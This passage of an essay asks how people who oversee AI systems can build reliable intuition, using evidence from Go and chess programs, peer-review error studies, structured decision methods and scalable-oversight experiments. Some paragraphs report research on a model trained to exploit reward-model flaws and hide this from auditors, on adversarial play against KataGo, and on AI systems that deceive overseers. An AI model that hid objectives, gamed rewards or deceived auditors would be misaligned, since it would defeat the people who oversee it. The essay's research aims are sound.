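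Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of the moves in the study differed from KataGo's choice, and Shin and colleagues found that these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer match any earlier game. The first new move in a game used to score 0.61 points worse than other moves. Other moves later improved by 0.60 points and first new moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. Shin and colleagues leave open whether trying new moves caused the better play.

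KataGo's estimates aren't perfect either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a strategy that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games and that people could learn to use. A player who had learned only from KataGo might have had the same weakness.

Go players chose for themselves what to study, whereas Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to teach particular ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers looked for "concepts", which they defined as patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if positions that illustrated it helped a weaker version of the program improve, which ruled out 97.6 per cent of them. They then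 dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder for not being distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games, which left fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four of these concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

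| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight concepts up and two down, each by a whole number of puzzles, the usual calculation gives at least about 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

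The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong do that anyway. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to test this.

An expert can think of the right idea and still reject it if an older habit outweighs it. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes teaching grandmasters a concept that involved gaining space on the board instead of hurrying to win back lost pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the training, but rejected its move in another one afterwards because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles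 but played something else.

### Why games are a favourable case

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people will adopt a machine's strategy and keep it if they would seldom find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. The researchers tested this with 1,155 people, who chose ten moves through a network of links worth different numbers of points. Someone who took 200 points at every step would earn 2,000. Someone who accepted three early losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 and earn up to 2,650.

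Of the 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered this strategy. The other 15 groups each had three trained programs among their first generation of players. Players in each later generation could choose a player from the previous one to copy. People in all 15 groups learned the strategy from the programs, and nine groups still had it in the fifth generation.

But the players saw each candidate's average score before choosing, and 87 per cent copied the highest scorer. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated groups whose scores were very noisy, the better strategy failed to spread or last. They contrast games with protein structure prediction, where AlphaFold does better than people but has not yet given them new intuitions about proteins.

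In Go, people can check whether a program plays better than they do. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has exceeded a rating of 3,900 on the Elo scale, which is used to predict who will win, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. The rules also stay the same, and a player who doubts a program's advice can try it out without risk.

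Another advantage of learning from game programs is that their developers trained them to win, not to persuade anyone that their moves are good. An overseer who learns research taste from a chatbot trained on human approval may learn what persuades people. The overseer also has no equivalent of a game score to show whether the chatbot's taste is better than their own.

### Practice cases with known answers

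If overseers can't get enough feedback from their work, they could practise on cases where someone already knows the answer. One way to make such cases is to plant errors, as Schroter and colleagues (2008) did in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of these in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Short training, randomly assigned to some of the reviewers, made only a slight difference. This is discouraging for plans to train good reviewers of AI research with a brief course.

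Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. AISI suggests studying how to help auditors when nearly all the work they see is fine. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If one AI output in 1,000 has a serious fault, an overseer who checks 50 a day will see one about every 20 working days. A manager who planted one fault a day would give the overseer more than 200 extra faults to find each year, and would learn how many the overseer caught.

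That catch rate applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones. People can only plant errors they have thought of, while training on approval tends to leave errors that people don't notice. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and had people insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, but they also tested the model on bugs that had occurred naturally (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, another team looks for them with AI help, and the organisers record which errors escape. Real mistakes that reviewers missed and others later discovered would make even better practice material, because nobody has to guess what reviewers overlook.

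Developers can also build a model with a known fault. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used in training, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the model's objective then investigated it. Three identified the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, did not.

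This is good practice in looking for hidden faults, but each model provides only one case. The fault may also be easier to find than a natural one because the researchers planted it. In this study they did so partly with documents describing the flaws, which a team could search for in the training data. If a model developed a harmful objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

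Finished research can provide many more cases. An overseer can read about two ideas, predict which worked better and look up the result. Wen, Si and colleagues used thousands of such pairs to train a model but didn't try to train their specialists with them. The specialists took nine minutes per pair. At that rate, a person could practise on 85 pairs in about 13 hours, while getting that many results from their own projects would take more than four years.

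Some of the answers will be wrong, because published results don't always hold up. Ideas that failed badly are mostly missing, and what worked on last year's models may not work on next year's. The judge also mustn't already know the result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research problems that people solved after an AI assistant's training data ends, so that the assistant can't know the answers either.

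Questions that specialists can answer but trainees can't are another source. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* proposed experiments on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided people and current AI systems fail. The specialists' answers show whether a method of oversight has helped. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described a similar arrangement for fact-checking. Ordinary raters worked with an AI assistant that was better at the task than they were, and expert fact-checkers were better than both.

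Bridgers warned that an average can hide harm. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose raters working alone are right 70 per cent of the time. They are then given an assistant that is right on 80 per cent of questions, and they get 90 per cent right when it is right and 40 per cent right when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 80 per cent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40), but they have become much worse at the questions the assistant gets wrong, where they are most needed. Trainers should therefore measure raters' accuracy on those questions separately.

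With this method, trainees learn to agree with specialists. That is useful if the specialists' judgement has met Kahneman and Klein's conditions. If it hasn't, trainees will also learn the specialists' mistakes. The method also doesn't work for questions that no specialist can answer, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant to help with.

### Using weak intuition more safely

Overseers will sometimes have to use intuitions they can't train. Klein's premortem can turn a vague worry into something a team can check. The team imagines that its plan has already failed, and a facilitator asks each member in turn for reasons, starting with the leader. An overseer could imagine that a system approved today has caused serious damage within a year, and write down how it happened.

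Kahneman and Klein base the premortem on a 1989 finding by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, but more criticisms aren't necessarily better ones. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. It reduced people's confidence in a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic more than listing pros and cons did. That helps if they were overconfident, but a method that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would produce the same result. A better test would use plans whose outcomes the researchers already knew and count how often people named the real cause of a failure.

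Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Before looking at a case, decision-makers list the aspects that matter. They then assess each aspect on its own evidence, as independently of the others as possible. They discuss the overall decision only after finishing all the assessments, when they may also use intuition.

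The protocol is meant to stop a first impression from influencing everything that follows. As with the observations of officer candidates, the average of equally good scores is more accurate when the scores overlap less. The gain from scoring aspects separately will be small if the aspects are in fact closely related. And if none of the scores predicts the outcome, keeping them separate won't make their average predict it.

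The evidence comes mainly from job interviews. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review put the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues revised these to 0.42 and 0.19 in 2022, which widened the gap. But structured interviews also ask everyone the same questions and use fixed scales, so delaying the overall impression can't account for all of the improvement.

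Kahneman's army interview is more direct evidence about that final impression. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he reports that the six ratings together predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviewers' overall judgements had. The intuitive rating that interviewers gave at the end predicted it just as well as the six combined. So intuition that had been nearly useless became moderately useful once interviewers had rated each aspect separately. But the army could learn that these were good aspects to rate because it could find out how its recruits performed. People who assess the safety of a new AI system have to choose the aspects without that feedback.

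### Failures that nobody can practise on

Overseers can't practise on real examples of a rare catastrophic failure in systems more capable than any yet tested. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test their solutions only on systems weaker than people. These systems often state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. An overseer who practised on a thousand such cases might get very good at spotting them and still miss a system that did neither.

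Waiting for real examples isn't an option either. If a failure occurs in one deployment in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 deployments to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. One case would hardly be enough to learn the warning signs from, and the first might be a catastrophe.

Developers can invent examples of how a system much more capable than people would fail, but those examples will depend on their own theories of how it would behave. Pilots can practise for an engine failure they have never experienced because engineers know how an aircraft flies without that engine. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how the more capable system would fail, so an overseer could score perfectly on simulated failures without learning the signs of a real one.
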